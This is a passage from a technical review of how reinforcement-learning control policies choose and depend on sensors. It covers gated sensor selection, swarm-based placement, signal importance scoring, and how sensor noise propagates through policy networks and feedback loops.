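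Their algorithm, S-PPO-CMA, has two phases. The first trains an ordinary policy with PPO-CMA, a variant of the widely used algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that also learns how much to vary its trial actions. The second phase freezes this policy and trains a copy of it behind a layer of gates, one for each sensor. If $o_i$ is a sensor's reading, the copy receives

$$\tilde o_i = p_i\, o_i + (1 - p_i)\,\bar o_i.$$

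An open gate ($p_i = 1$) lets the sensor's reading through, while a closed gate ($p_i = 0$) replaces it with $\bar o_i$, a slowly updated average of that sensor's past readings. The replacement is this average rather than zero because zero would make gates on sensors with a large average pressure train much faster than the others.

The number of open gates is a whole number, so training can't reduce it by following a gradient. To get around this, the algorithm makes each gate random:

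$$p_i = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(a + (b-a)\,\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\Big[\log\tfrac{u_i}{1-u_i} + \alpha_i\Big]\right),\,0,\,1\right).$$

Here $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\alpha_i$ is a trainable number that makes the gate more likely to open as it rises. Because $a$ is below 0 and $b$ is above 1, clipping makes many gates fully closed or fully open. The expected number of gates that are at least partly open is now a smooth function,

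$$N(\alpha) = \sum_i \sigma\!\left(\alpha_i - \beta \log\tfrac{-a}{b}\right).$$

Training minimises the difference between the copy's actions and those of the frozen policy, plus $\lambda$ times a penalty that grows with $N(\alpha)$. A second penalty applies to any sensor whose readings correlate above 0.99 with those of a sensor with a higher $\alpha$, so that near-duplicates aren't both kept. Training produces a layout and a policy that already works with it. The user can't set the number of sensors directly and has to try different values of $\lambda$, repeating the second phase for each. This still takes far less computation than training thousands of policies.

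The policy reduced drag by about 11% with one sensor and about 18% with five, and adding more did not improve the result. A policy trained in the ordinary way with 12 sensors reached 18.4%. Placement seems to matter a great deal with so few sensors. According to Xu and Zhang, an earlier study of a similar flow used 151 sensors, and new policies trained with 5 or 11 did far worse.

The plateau occurred partly because the five-sensor policy had nearly reached the maximum drag reduction of about 18.3%, which would require removing the vortex shedding completely. A policy can also reduce drag substantially without stabilising the flow much. The single-sensor policy achieved more than half of the possible reduction, but Paris and colleagues report that it could not noticeably stabilise the shedding, whereas policies with three or more sensors kept the flow much steadier.

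The algorithm never selected a sensor on the centreline, probably because of symmetry. A flow and its mirror image produce the same pressure there but require opposite actions from the jets, so a centreline reading can't determine which jet should blow. A centreline sensor may still help reconstruct the state, for example by detecting changes that affect both sides equally.

Each layout also contained all the sensors of the smaller ones, which Paris and colleagues take as a sign that the problem is well behaved. However, they did not compare the layouts with an exhaustive search, and the algorithm could choose only from the 15 positions it was given. In separate tests, they trained ten policies on each of several regular layouts. Performance fell when they moved a block of six sensors away from the column nearest the cylinder, and adding a column five diameters downstream did not improve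 it. These results broadly agree with the algorithm's choices.

With two sensors, the layout hardly differs from what reconstruction would favour. Both sensors are close to the peaks of two of the three strongest POD patterns, which together contain over 95% of the energy as the uncontrolled flow develops its vortices. With more sensors, the algorithm tends to concentrate them in one of the outer rows. Paris and colleagues suspect that this is worse for reconstruction but better for tracking the vortices that pass along that row. They did not train a policy on five sensors chosen for reconstruction, so it isn't known how much the difference affects drag reduction.

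### Searching for positions with a swarm

Copying an existing policy's actions weights all action errors equally, although some do more harm than others. Xu and Zhang avoid this problem by scoring each sensor layout on the performance of a policy trained with it, but this takes much more computation.

The test system is a one-dimensional model of a thin layer of air moving over a flat plate, where small disturbances grow as they travel. Noise enters at position 35, the actuator is at 400, and the controller is scored on the disturbance that remains at 700. Sensors can be placed anywhere between 370 and 430, because preliminary tests suggested that sensors outside this range made little difference.

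Particle swarm optimisation searches this range with 50 "particles", each of which is a complete layout, for example a list of eight positions. The particles move according to

$$v \leftarrow w v + c_1 r_1 (x_{\text{own}} - x) + c_2 r_2 (x_{\text{swarm}} - x),$$

where $x$ is the particle's current layout, $v$ is its velocity, $x_{\text{own}}$ is the best layout that particle has found, and $x_{\text{swarm}}$ is the best that any particle has found. The other symbols are weights. To score a layout, the method trains a new policy for 350 episodes and averages the remaining disturbance over the ten best. A single update of the whole swarm therefore takes 17,500 training episodes, and the search needs many updates.

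Xu and Zhang tried to run the search in a two-dimensional simulation of the airflow, but it required too much computation. Instead, they trained new policies in the two-dimensional flow using the sensor layouts found in the one-dimensional model. The table gives the resulting disturbance energy downstream of the actuator, as a share of its value without control.

| Number of sensors | Energy removed | Energy remaining |
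|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.03% | 3.97% |
| 2 | 97.39% | 2.61% |
| 4 | 99.12% | 0.88% |
| 6 | 99.26% | 0.74% |
| 8 | 99.49% | 0.51% |
| 10 | 99.37% | 0.63% |

Eight sensors gave the best result, leaving about an eighth as much energy as one sensor did. Ten did slightly worse than eight. The one-dimensional model showed the same trend, except that ten sensors did about as well as eight. Extra sensors can't reduce the best achievable performance, because a ten-sensor layout can include the best eight positions and a policy can ignore the other two readings. The slight loss with ten must therefore come from the search, the training or the move to a different flow. Eight is the best number this procedure found, but a better search might find a ten-sensor layout that does better.

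The transferred layout also performed worse under stronger disturbances. With five times the noise, the eight-sensor policy removed only 89.68% of the energy. Xu and Zhang suggest that a layout from a linear model may be unsuitable for stronger, nonlinear disturbances. However, performance improved when they let the actuator act on a slightly larger region, so the sensors were not the only limit.

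### Ranking signals by their effect on the actions

A legged robot's sensors are mostly in fixed places, so the choice is between kinds of signal. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, study a simulated four-legged robot with nine kinds of signal, made up of 64 numbers. They train policies on all 64 numbers to recover from a fall, trot and bound, then measure how much each number affects the policy's actions.

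A simple derivative of the action with respect to a signal can mislead, because a network may rely on a signal and still respond very little to small changes around its current value. Yu and colleagues use *integrated gradients*, which averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline, here zero, to the current reading. For signal $x_i$ and a policy with several actions $F_j$, the score is

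$$G_i = \sum_j \left| \frac{x_i}{25} \sum_{k=1}^{25} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\!\left(\tfrac{k}{25}\,x\right) \right|.$$

The method keeps only the amount by which each score exceeds the overall average. It adds these amounts up over the whole movement, averages them over the numbers that make up each kind of signal, and converts the results to percentages. This needs only one trained policy and some extra passes through its network, whereas testing signals by removing them would require a new training run for each one. The network must be differentiable and already able to perform the task.

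Four kinds of signal accounted for about 80% of the total importance: joint positions, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the body's linear and angular velocity. For trotting and bounding, the same signals remained the most important on uneven ground and at step rates of 1, 2 and 5 Hz. Yu and colleagues then trained new policies on only the most important signals for each task. Recovery policies used joint positions and gravity, and their average score was 94.7% of the full policy's. Trotting policies also used linear velocity and reached 99.1%, while bounding policies used all four signals and reached 93.7%. Policies trained on the five other kinds of signal reached only 11.7% of the full policy's forward speed in trotting and 5.9% in bounding. For recovery, a policy could still perform well with those five, but training succeeded much less often. The four main signals were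 also enough to learn two new gaits, pacing and galloping.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new policies also had a better training procedure. They began each episode in one of a few poses chosen for the task, while the full policies started in random poses. The chosen poses may have made up for some of the missing information. The trotting and bounding policies also received a clock signal that marks the phase of each step, and it influenced the actions more than any sensor signal. Yu and colleagues note that the clock may explain why foot contact ranked so low.

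Dropping a signal doesn't always remove a sensor either. The encoders that measure joint positions also supply joint velocities, and the robot can calculate its foot positions from its joint angles. The body's linear velocity is one of the four important signals, but a real robot has to estimate it from leg movements and accelerations.

A policy can use a signal that the task doesn't require, so a high score doesn't show that a sensor is necessary. Integrated gradients would probably have given a high score to the sensor that Raffin and colleagues corrupted, although the task hardly needed it. Scores can also understate a sensor's importance. If two sensors give the same reading, the network may rely partly on each, and both can then look less important than either would alone. Adding scores over time could also hide a signal that is vital only briefly, such as at the start of a fall. Retraining,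 as Yu and colleagues did, is therefore essential to the method.

### A layout may suit only one kind of policy

Whether a sensor is necessary can depend on how the policy performs the task. In McFassel and Shell's building example, the fastest route requires a robot to distinguish two regions that look the same to its sensors, while a longer route does not. S-PPO-CMA would have trouble finding a solution like the longer route because it scores a layout by how well it reproduces the original policy's actions. If that policy takes the fastest route, a layout that works only with the longer one will score badly.

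How often the controller acts can also affect how many sensors it needs. Xu and Zhang's policy holds each action for 30 time steps. One upstream sensor measures only a single point of the disturbance that will pass the actuator during that time, so the policy needs several sensors to choose a suitable action. Their best four-sensor layout, with two sensors upstream and two downstream, did better than one with all four upstream. Conventional controllers for such flows can often work with one sensor because they estimate the full state from a model and past readings, and can adjust the action at every step. The eight-sensor result therefore applies to a memoryless policy that acts infrequently, and adding memory or acting more often could reduce the number of sensors needed.

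Comparing layouts fairly means training a suitable policy for each, and all these methods try to avoid the computation this takes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) reduces it by reusing one recording of the full states, actions and rewards from an earlier controller. For any proposed layout, a program can calculate what the sensors would have read at each moment and train a policy on those readings without running another simulation. This training is "offline", meaning the policy can't try an action to find out what happens. To discourage actions that the recording doesn't cover, the algorithm learns several estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest.

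One test used a chaotic one-dimensional system with four actuators, eight sensors and a recording of 10,000 runs under a mediocre policy. Three of the four sensor layouts produced better policies than the recorded one. The fourth, with its sensors furthest from the actuators, did worse. In a test on flow over an airfoil with six sensors, policies for three layouts performed about as well as the recorded policy.

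These policies still needed a separate training run for each layout, and they did poorly if the sensors moved. To solve this, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* adds a second network that takes the sensor positions as input and outputs the weights of the policy network. During training, the sensors move at random by up to about 4% of the length of the system. The resulting policy kept most of its performance in tests on shifted layouts without retraining, but it has to be given the new positions, so it can't handle a sensor that has slipped unnoticed.

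Training can also optimise the sensor positions. In the chaotic system, it moved four different starting layouts towards similar but not identical patterns. Returns improved for the two layouts that started out worse and stayed about the same for the other two. When the sensors were then shifted at random, all four did better than they had without this optimisation.

Because the recordings come from a controlled system, they avoid some of the problems of uncontrolled data, but they cover only the states that one controller visited. A sensor layout that depends on a very different way of controlling the flow may therefore look worse than it is. The method also needs the full state at every moment, which engineers can rarely measure on a real machine. In simulation, storing the 2,000 runs of the airfoil took about 1.5 terabytes.

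## How does noise travel through the policy network and the feedback loop?

Every sensor supplies noise as well as information. The policy network turns that noise into action errors, which disturb the state, and the sensors then measure the disturbed state with new errors. Removing a sensor or changing the policy's gains alters this whole cycle. This section covers the network first and then the loop.

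### From reading errors to action errors

Let $o$ be the true values, $\varepsilon$ the errors in the readings and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of those errors. If the errors are small, the policy $\pi$ is nearly linear over their range, and

$$\pi(o + \varepsilon) \approx \pi(o) + J\varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(a) \approx J\,\Sigma\,J^{\mathsf T}.$$

Here $a$ is the action and $J$ is the sensitivity matrix, or Jacobian, which contains the rate at which each action changes with each reading.

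The formula accounts for errors that sensors share. Suppose a pole-balancing policy reacts to the difference between two angle readings, with sensitivities of 50 and −50, and the error in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.01 radians. If the errors are independent, they give the push a standard deviation of 0.71. If both readings have the same error, it cancels and doesn't affect the push. For a policy that adds the two readings, with sensitivities of 50 and 50, the standard deviation is still 0.71 when the errors are independent but 1.0 when they are shared.

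Many policy networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, or leaky ReLU neurons, which multiply negative inputs by a small number such as 0.01. These networks are piecewise linear, so the linear formula is exact as long as the noise doesn't push any neuron's input across zero, as Adams and Venturi (2026) point out in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*. They also report from earlier work that the formula gave accurate statistics for fairly large errors, even when some neurons' inputs crossed zero.

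### Curvature and saturation

Noise that averages zero in the readings can still change the average action. The next term of the expansion gives, for each action,

$$\mathbb{E}[a] \approx \pi(o) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of that action. For example, let $a = \tanh(2o)$ with a true value of $o = 0.5$ and noise of 0.2. The correct action is 0.76, but the average action is about 0.05 lower, because the curve flattens towards 1 and errors upwards add less than errors downwards subtract. White noise in the sensor has become a small bias in the action, and averaging over many steps won't remove it.

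In a ReLU network, all the curvature is at the points where neurons switch on, so the Hessian formula doesn't apply. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, derive the exact mean and variance for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian noise. If a neuron's input has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output is

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma),$$

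where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. At $\mu = 0$ the noiseless output is zero, but the average output is $0.40\sigma$. The shift falls to $0.08\sigma$ at $\mu = \sigma$ and to less than $0.01\sigma$ at $\mu = 2\sigma$. Only neurons close to switching therefore contribute much, and their shifts partly cancel if the output layer gives them opposite signs. Thompson and McCrory compared their formulas with random sampling on a network that estimates battery health, and the difference shrank with the number of samples at the rate that correct formulas would produce.

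For deeper networks, *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) computes the mean and covariance one layer at a time. A layer with weight matrix $W$ turns the covariance $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^{\mathsf T}$, and a second formula gives the effect of the activation function. The method treats the input to each activation as Gaussian. If the sensor noise is Gaussian, this assumption is exact for the first hidden layer and approximate for later ones.

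Many policies push actuators to or near their limits much of the time. The output is flat there, so $J$ is close to zero and noise hardly changes the action. But a policy that saturates often must also switch from one limit to the other, and it is very sensitive to noise near the switching point. The extreme case is a policy that pushes with $+1$ if the reading is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Its average push at true value $\mu$ is $2\Phi(\mu/\sigma) - 1$, which follows from the formula Wright and colleagues give for an on/off neuron. Noise thus turns a hard switch into a gradual average response, with a slope of about $0.8/\sigma$ near zero. Doubling the noise halves that slope, so the controller corrects small deviations less strongly on average, although each push is still at full strength.

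### The Lipschitz bound and why it is loose

The linear formula describes typical errors around one state. A Lipschitz constant $L$ gives a guarantee for every state and every error, $\|\pi(o+\varepsilon) - \pi(o)\| \le L\|\varepsilon\|$. Computing the smallest valid $L$ for a neural network is NP-hard, as Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) note in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, so engineers usually settle for an upper bound. Common activation functions never stretch a difference between two inputs, so only the weight matrices can do that, and

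$$L \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_M\|,$$

where each norm is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector.

This product can be far too high because it multiplies the layers' largest stretches together, even if they occur in different directions. For example, in a network of two layers without activation functions, the first might multiply one component by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second might do the reverse. The product of the norms is 100, but the two layers together leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The calculation also treats every relevant neuron as switched on, and any global constant has to cover states that the controller may never visit.

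Barbara and colleagues built networks to satisfy a chosen bound on sensitivity and trained them to play the video game Pong. To measure how loose the bound was, they searched for the largest sensitivity in each network. With a guaranteed bound of 10, the search found 2.78 for networks using ordinary matrices rescaled to a norm of 1, and 8.99 for networks using orthogonal matrices. Orthogonal matrices stretch all directions equally, so mismatch between layers can't make the product of their norms too high. The search may have missed the true maximum, so the real gaps could be smaller.

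A guarantee on the action does not give a useful guarantee on the return. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, study policies that learn by imitating an expert. They prove that errors of size at most $\epsilon$, if $\epsilon$ is small enough, reduce the return of a deterministic policy by no more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(L_r + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}L_P\right) L\,\epsilon,$$

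where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, and $L_r$ and $L_P$ limit how fast the rewards and the transition probabilities change with state and action. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and every other constant equal to 1, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is 10,000. An error of 0.01 then gives a maximum loss of 100, which is the largest return the policy could earn in the first place. The guarantee says nothing at that point, and a policy that exceeds it may still be perfectly sound. Wu and colleagues themselves caution that a large Lipschitz constant doesn't make a policy fragile.

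### Do fewer sensors mean less noise?

Mondal and Jagtap credit the smaller number of noisy channels for how their 15-sensor engine controller coped with noise, compared with the 100-sensor version. Whether fewer channels help depends on how the policy's sensitivities change with their number. For one action and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of $N$ sensors, the formula $J\Sigma J^{\mathsf T}$ becomes

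$$\sigma_a = \sigma\sqrt{J_1^2 + J_2^2 + \dots + J_N^2}.$$

| Sensitivity to each sensor | Action noise | With 100 sensors | With 15 sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g/N$ | $g\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ | $0.10\,g\sigma$ | $0.26\,g\sigma$ |
| $g/\sqrt{N}$ | $g\sigma$ | $g\sigma$ | $g\sigma$ |
| $g$ | $g\sigma\sqrt{N}$ | $10\,g\sigma$ | $3.87\,g\sigma$ |

A policy that averages $N$ redundant sensors has a sensitivity of $g/N$ to each one, so cutting 100 sensors to 15 makes its actions 2.58 times noisier. If the sensitivities don't shrink as sensors are added, the same cut reduces the action noise by a factor of 2.58. If the noise comes from something all the sensors share, such as a fluctuating power supply, the averaging policy's action noise is $g\sigma$ regardless of the number of sensors.

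Training without noise does not favor policies that average their sensors. Suppose 100 sensors all report the same signal and the best action equals that signal. A linear policy can give every reading a weight of 0.01, or it can give fifty readings a weight of 1.01 and the other fifty a weight of −0.99. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the two policies take the same actions and earn the same returns in a noise-free simulation. If each sensor has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the action noise is $0.1\sigma$ for the first policy and about $10\sigma$ for the second.

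Which weights training finds depends mostly on where it starts. Because all the readings are identical, every weight receives the same update, and any difference between two weights at the start remains at the end. Let the starting weights be random with a standard deviation of $c/\sqrt{N}$, and let training bring their sum to $g$. On average, the action noise is then

$$\sigma_a^2 = \sigma^2\left[\frac{g^2}{N} + c^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\right].$$

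The $g^2/N$ term comes from the averaging policy, and the other term is left over from the random initial weights. Standard initialisation makes the variance of the weights inversely proportional to the number of inputs, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explain in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. This corresponds to $c$ of about 1. With $g = 1$, the action noise is then $\sigma$ for any number of sensors. With $g = 3$, it rises from $1.04\sigma$ to $1.24\sigma$ when the number of sensors falls from 100 to 15. Noise-free training is therefore likely to produce a result close to the middle row of the table, where the number of redundant sensors hardly matters. The bottom row would require unusually large initial weights, or sensors that each carry a separate signal needing its own strong response.

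*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a similar result for networks that sort inputs into two classes. If the training data vary in only some directions, the first layer's weights in all the other directions keep their starting values throughout training. For $d$ inputs with $\ell$ unused directions, and $k$ of $m$ neurons switched on, the network's sensitivity in the unused directions is very likely to lie between $\sqrt{k\ell/(2md)}$ and $\sqrt{2k\ell/(md)}$. For example, suppose the clean readings of 100 pressure sensors follow only 10 independent patterns, and half the neurons are on. Independent sensor noise also varies in the other 90 directions, where the sensitivity is very likely to be between 0.47 and 0.95.

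This gives some support to the idea that using fewer sensors can help. With 10 patterns, 100 sensors leave 90 unused directions and 15 sensors leave only 5, so going from 100 to 15 reduces the action noise from unused directions by a factor of about 1.6. But the noise from responding to the real patterns grows by a factor of up to 2.58, because there are fewer readings to average, so the total action noise can rise or fall.

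Melamed and colleagues also show that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on the squared size of the weights, reduce the leftover sensitivity. A policy trained that way should be closer to the averaging case, and removing sensors would harm it more. But their proofs cover classifiers trained by plain gradient descent, with only the first layer trained. Reinforcement learning usually uses optimisers that scale each weight's step separately, so the unused directions may not stay exactly fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' image classifiers still suggest that the effect of the starting weights survives ordinary training. After training, their vulnerability to deliberately chosen errors continued to grow with the number of inputs, as it does at initialisation, and this growth faded under strong regularisation.

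An engineer can answer the question for a particular policy by recording a run without sensor noise and computing $J$ at each step. The sum of the squared sensitivities gives the action noise directly, and repeating this for policies with 15, 50 and 100 sensors shows which row of the table applies. Splitting $J$ into a part along the recorded patterns and a part perpendicular to them shows how much of the noise is left over from initialisation. Each sensor count needs several training runs because the leftover part is random. The engineer can also isolate the network's contribution by adding noise to the recorded readings and feeding them to the policy, without letting its actions affect the system. In a live run, noisy actions change the state, which makes the network's contribution hard to separate from the feedback loop's.

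### Noise in the feedback loop

The smallest useful example of a loop has one state, which grows by 20% per step without control, and a policy with gain $k$ that reads it with error $n$:

$$x' = 1.2x + u, \qquad u = -k(x + n).$$

Substituting the action gives $x' = (1.2 - k)x - kn$. A deviation shrinks over time if $1.2 - k$ is between −1 and 1, so the gain must be between 0.2 and 2.2. If the noise is white with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance $V$ of the state settles where one step leaves it unchanged:

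$$V = (1.2 - k)^2 V + k^2\sigma^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{k^2\sigma^2}{1 - (1.2 - k)^2}.$$

A constant bias $b$ shifts the resting point of the state. Setting $x' = x$ and $n = b$ gives the size of the shift, $kb/(k - 0.2)$.

| Gain $k$ | Deviation left after one step | State variance, white noise | State variance, slow noise | Shift from bias $b$ | Standard deviation of action, white noise |
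|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | $0.64\sigma^2$ | $8.2\sigma^2$ | $5b$ | $0.32\sigma$ |
| 0.367 | 83% | $0.44\sigma^2$ | $3.1\sigma^2$ | $2.2b$ | $0.44\sigma$ |
| 0.62 | 58% | $0.58\sigma^2$ | $1.8\sigma^2$ | $1.48b$ | $0.78\sigma$ |
| 1.1 | 10% | $1.22\sigma^2$ | $1.5\sigma^2$ | $1.22b$ | $1.64\sigma$ |

For white noise, the best gain is 0.367. A lower gain puts less noise into the action but corrects the state so slowly that the effects of old errors build up. A higher gain corrects the state quickly but overreacts to each new error. The minimum of $0.44\sigma^2$ equals the smallest prediction error possible for any controller, according to the information calculation for the same system, so memory would not improve on this simple policy here.

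The highest of these gains works best against a bias. At $k = 0.25$, a sensor that is wrong by 1 unit holds the state 5 units from its target, although the same controller performs quite well under white noise of the same size. A single error $n$ shifts the state by $-kn$, and the shift then shrinks by the factor $1.2 - k$ at each step. Successive white-noise errors have random signs, so their shifts partly cancel, but a bias shifts the state in the same direction every time. These shifts add up in full, and the longer each one lasts, the larger the sum.

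Real sensor errors are often neither white nor constant. The "slow noise" column covers errors with a step-to-step correlation of 0.9. These errors average zero in the long run, but they persist long enough that a gain of 1.1 produces half the variance of the gain that is best for white noise. If a sensor has white noise of 1 and a bias of 0.5, the gain that minimises the mean squared deviation is about 0.62. The right gain therefore depends on how long the errors last. Training with white noise alone favours low gains, which are wrong for a sensor that drifts.

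Training without noise favours a high gain. If control effort isn't penalized, the best policy for perfect readings is $k = 1.2$, which removes any deviation in one step. When the readings contain white noise, that policy gives a state variance of $1.44\sigma^2$, more than three times the minimum.

As in the information calculation, noise alone never makes this linear system fail, but noise combined with an actuator limit can. If the push can't exceed 1, the controller can't bring back any state beyond 5, because at 5 the growth of 20% per step already equals the strongest push. With $\sigma = 1$ and the best gain, the state's standard deviation is 0.66, so the state will almost never reach 5, which is more than seven standard deviations away. With $\sigma = 3$, the standard deviation would be about 2 even without the limit, and the state would be beyond 5 in about 1% of steps. Going beyond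 5 once is enough to lose control permanently, so the controller soon fails.

The same calculation works for systems with many states, sensors and actuators. With linearised dynamics $x' = Ax + Bu$ and readings $Cx$, the covariance $P$ of the state satisfies

$$P = (A + BJC)\,P\,(A + BJC)^{\mathsf T} + B\,J\Sigma J^{\mathsf T}B^{\mathsf T}.$$

The network's action covariance $J\Sigma J^{\mathsf T}$ appears on the right-hand side, and $J$ also appears in the factor that determines how fast deviations die out. Lowering every sensitivity to reduce the noise in the actions therefore also weakens the correction, as happens with the lowest gain in the table.

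Adams and Venturi use a similar step-by-step calculation for networks that forecast a system by repeatedly taking their own output as input. They include uncertainty in the network's parameters, whose unknown error stays the same throughout a forecast. A correlation builds up between this fixed error and the state, so the calculation needs an extra term for it, as it would for a fixed sensor bias. In their tests on chaotic systems, the variance of a single Gaussian carried forward this way soon grew rapidly, and the predictions became unstable. The predictions remained stable over long forecasts when they instead used many points, each with its own small Gaussian, and resampled regularly. Linear formulas are likely to be just as unreliable for a controller once noise moves the state far from where $J$ was computed.

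### Where a small error reverses the action

Linear formulas fail at a decision boundary, where the policy changes abruptly from one action to another. The action is constant on either side, so $J$ is zero there and $J\Sigma J^{\mathsf T}$ predicts no action noise, but even a tiny error at the boundary can switch the action.

A good policy can have sharp boundaries where its output changes abruptly. Barbara and colleagues trained a policy to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The policy switches the torque between its limits of ±1 newton-metre at such boundaries, which is close to optimal when sensor readings are perfect. Near a boundary, however, a small reading error may make the motor apply full torque in the wrong direction.

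de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, show how this can cause a crash. A simulated vehicle moves forward at constant speed towards an obstacle and must steer around it to reach a target on the far side. They trained a policy with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each available action and picks the best. The task is symmetrical, and the policy learned to pass the obstacle on the left if the vehicle is left of the centreline and on the right otherwise. They then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measured sideways position. Vehicles that started 0.15 to either side got past. A vehicle that started on the centreline hit the obstacle.

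Near the centreline, the readings fall sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, so the policy alternates between steering left and steering right. On average, the vehicle heads straight towards the obstacle. de Priester and colleagues warn that arbitrarily small noise can cause this, which is true if the errors have the wrong sign at every step. With independent random errors, the policy picks the correct side slightly more often than not and the vehicle gradually leaves the centreline, but it may reach the obstacle first.

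They call the places where trajectories split in opposite directions *critical points*, and they also found one in a second task, where a policy trained with PPO had to rotate a point around a circle to a target by the shorter route. With noise of 0.1, a point that started exactly opposite the target was still close to its starting position after four seconds.

Smoothing the policy doesn't remove a critical point. A policy that changes continuously from steering left to steering right must steer straight ahead somewhere in between. The remedy of de Priester and colleagues is hysteresis, which means that the controller keeps to its current choice until the readings clearly contradict it. Their method has these steps:

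1. Train an ordinary policy and locate its critical points, which divide the states into two regions.
2. Extend each region across the boundary, by running the system backwards in time from near the critical points. The two regions now overlap.
3. Train a separate policy on each extended region, starting from the original one. One policy always goes left, for example, and the other always goes right.
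4. Run one policy at a time, and switch only when a reading falls outside the region of the policy in use.

In simulations with the same noise, the combined controller steered past the obstacle and reached the target from every tested start, including those where the DQN policy crashed. It also moved the point on the circle away from its critical position.

The overlap has to be wide enough that noise alone can't cause repeated switching. de Priester and colleagues require it to be wider than the magnitude of the noise, and estimate that it was at least 0.11 in the obstacle task, where the noise magnitude was 0.1. That may be too narrow. If an error can be 0.1 in either direction, two readings of the same position can differ by 0.2, so the overlap has to be wider than 0.2 to rule out repeated switching. The overlap in the circle task was ample, at about 0.8 radians.

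Both tasks have a two-dimensional state and a boundary that is easy to find. Locating every critical point of a policy with 100 inputs would be much harder, and a task with many obstacles could need many regions. The controller also has to store one bit to track which policy is active, and because that bit depends on past readings, the controller is no longer memoryless.

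## Can memory or state estimation replace missing sensors?

The hysteresis controller stores one bit about the past. A controller that stores more can sometimes do without a sensor, because a quantity that no sensor measures may still affect later readings from the other sensors. This works only if the system is observable.

### Recovering velocity from position

Suppose a sensor measures a cart's position every 10 milliseconds with an independent error of 1 mm, and there is no velocity sensor. A velocity calculated from two successive readings then has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 1\text{ mm} / 10\text{ ms} = 0.14$ m/s. A straight line fitted to the last $n$ readings does much better. For position noise $\sigma$ and sampling interval $\Delta t$, the standard error of its slope is

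$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma}{\Delta t}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}},$$

which is 0.011 m/s for ten readings, about thirteen times lower.

The slope lags the cart's current velocity because it matches the velocity at the middle of the ten readings, 45 ms before the latest one. If the cart accelerates at 1 m/s², its velocity has changed by 0.045 m/s since then, which is four times the slope's random error. At that acceleration, a line through six readings gives the smallest total error, about 0.035 m/s. A parabola fitted to all ten readings removes the lag as long as the acceleration is constant, but its random error is 0.041 m/s.

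Remembering past actions can remove the lag without adding noise. If the cart accelerates because the controller pushed it, the controller can calculate the effect of those pushes and correct the slope. This brings the error back to 0.011 m/s. But the correction requires a model of how the cart responds to pushes. If the motor is 10% weaker than the model assumes, a tenth of the lag error remains.

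### Delay embedding

The general version of this idea is *delay embedding*, which treats readings from different times as if they came from different sensors. Suppose the pressure behind a cylinder varies as $\sin\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the position in the vortex-shedding cycle. A reading of 0.5 occurs twice per cycle, once while the pressure rises and once while it falls. The reading from a quarter of a cycle earlier is $-\cos\varphi$. The two readings trace a circle when plotted against each other, and each point on it corresponds to exactly one moment in the cycle.

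Takens' theorem (1981) extends this to more complicated motion. If a system settles onto a smooth set of states with dimension $d$, then $2d+1$ successive readings of almost any single quantity are enough to identify the state. But the theorem assumes exact readings. Two readings of the wave taken a hundredth of a cycle apart differ by at most about 6% of its amplitude, so even small noise would hide the difference. The theorem also assumes that nobody is controlling the system. Under control, different states can produce the same readings if the actions differed, so the history must also include the actions.

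### Four ways to use the past

| Method | What the policy receives | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked observations | The last $N$ readings and actions | A choice of $N$ | Inputs multiply with $N$, and older readings are lost |
| Recurrent network | A summary that the network updates at every step | Training on sequences | Training can fail to find a useful summary |
| Separate filter | An estimate of the state | A model of the system and its noise | Errors in the model bias the estimate |
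| Learned predictive model | The model's internal summary, or a filter's estimate based on the model | Data that cover the states the controller will visit | Predictions can fail in unfamiliar states |

A filter alternates between prediction and correction. The model predicts the state $\hat x^-$ from the previous estimate and action, and the next reading $y$ corrects it:

$$\hat x = \hat x^- + K\,(y - C\hat x^-).$$

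Here $C$ describes what the sensors measure. The matrix $K$ is large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the readings are noisy. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the Kalman filter gives the best $K$ exactly.

Memory doesn't always improve control. In the one-state loop of the previous section, a filter wouldn't help. If control effort isn't penalized, the best action cancels the whole estimated deviation, so the predicted deviation at the next step is always zero and the new estimate is a fixed fraction of the latest reading. If the motor were too weak to cancel the estimated deviation in one step, the controller would need to remember what was left.

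### Early experiments with recurrent policies

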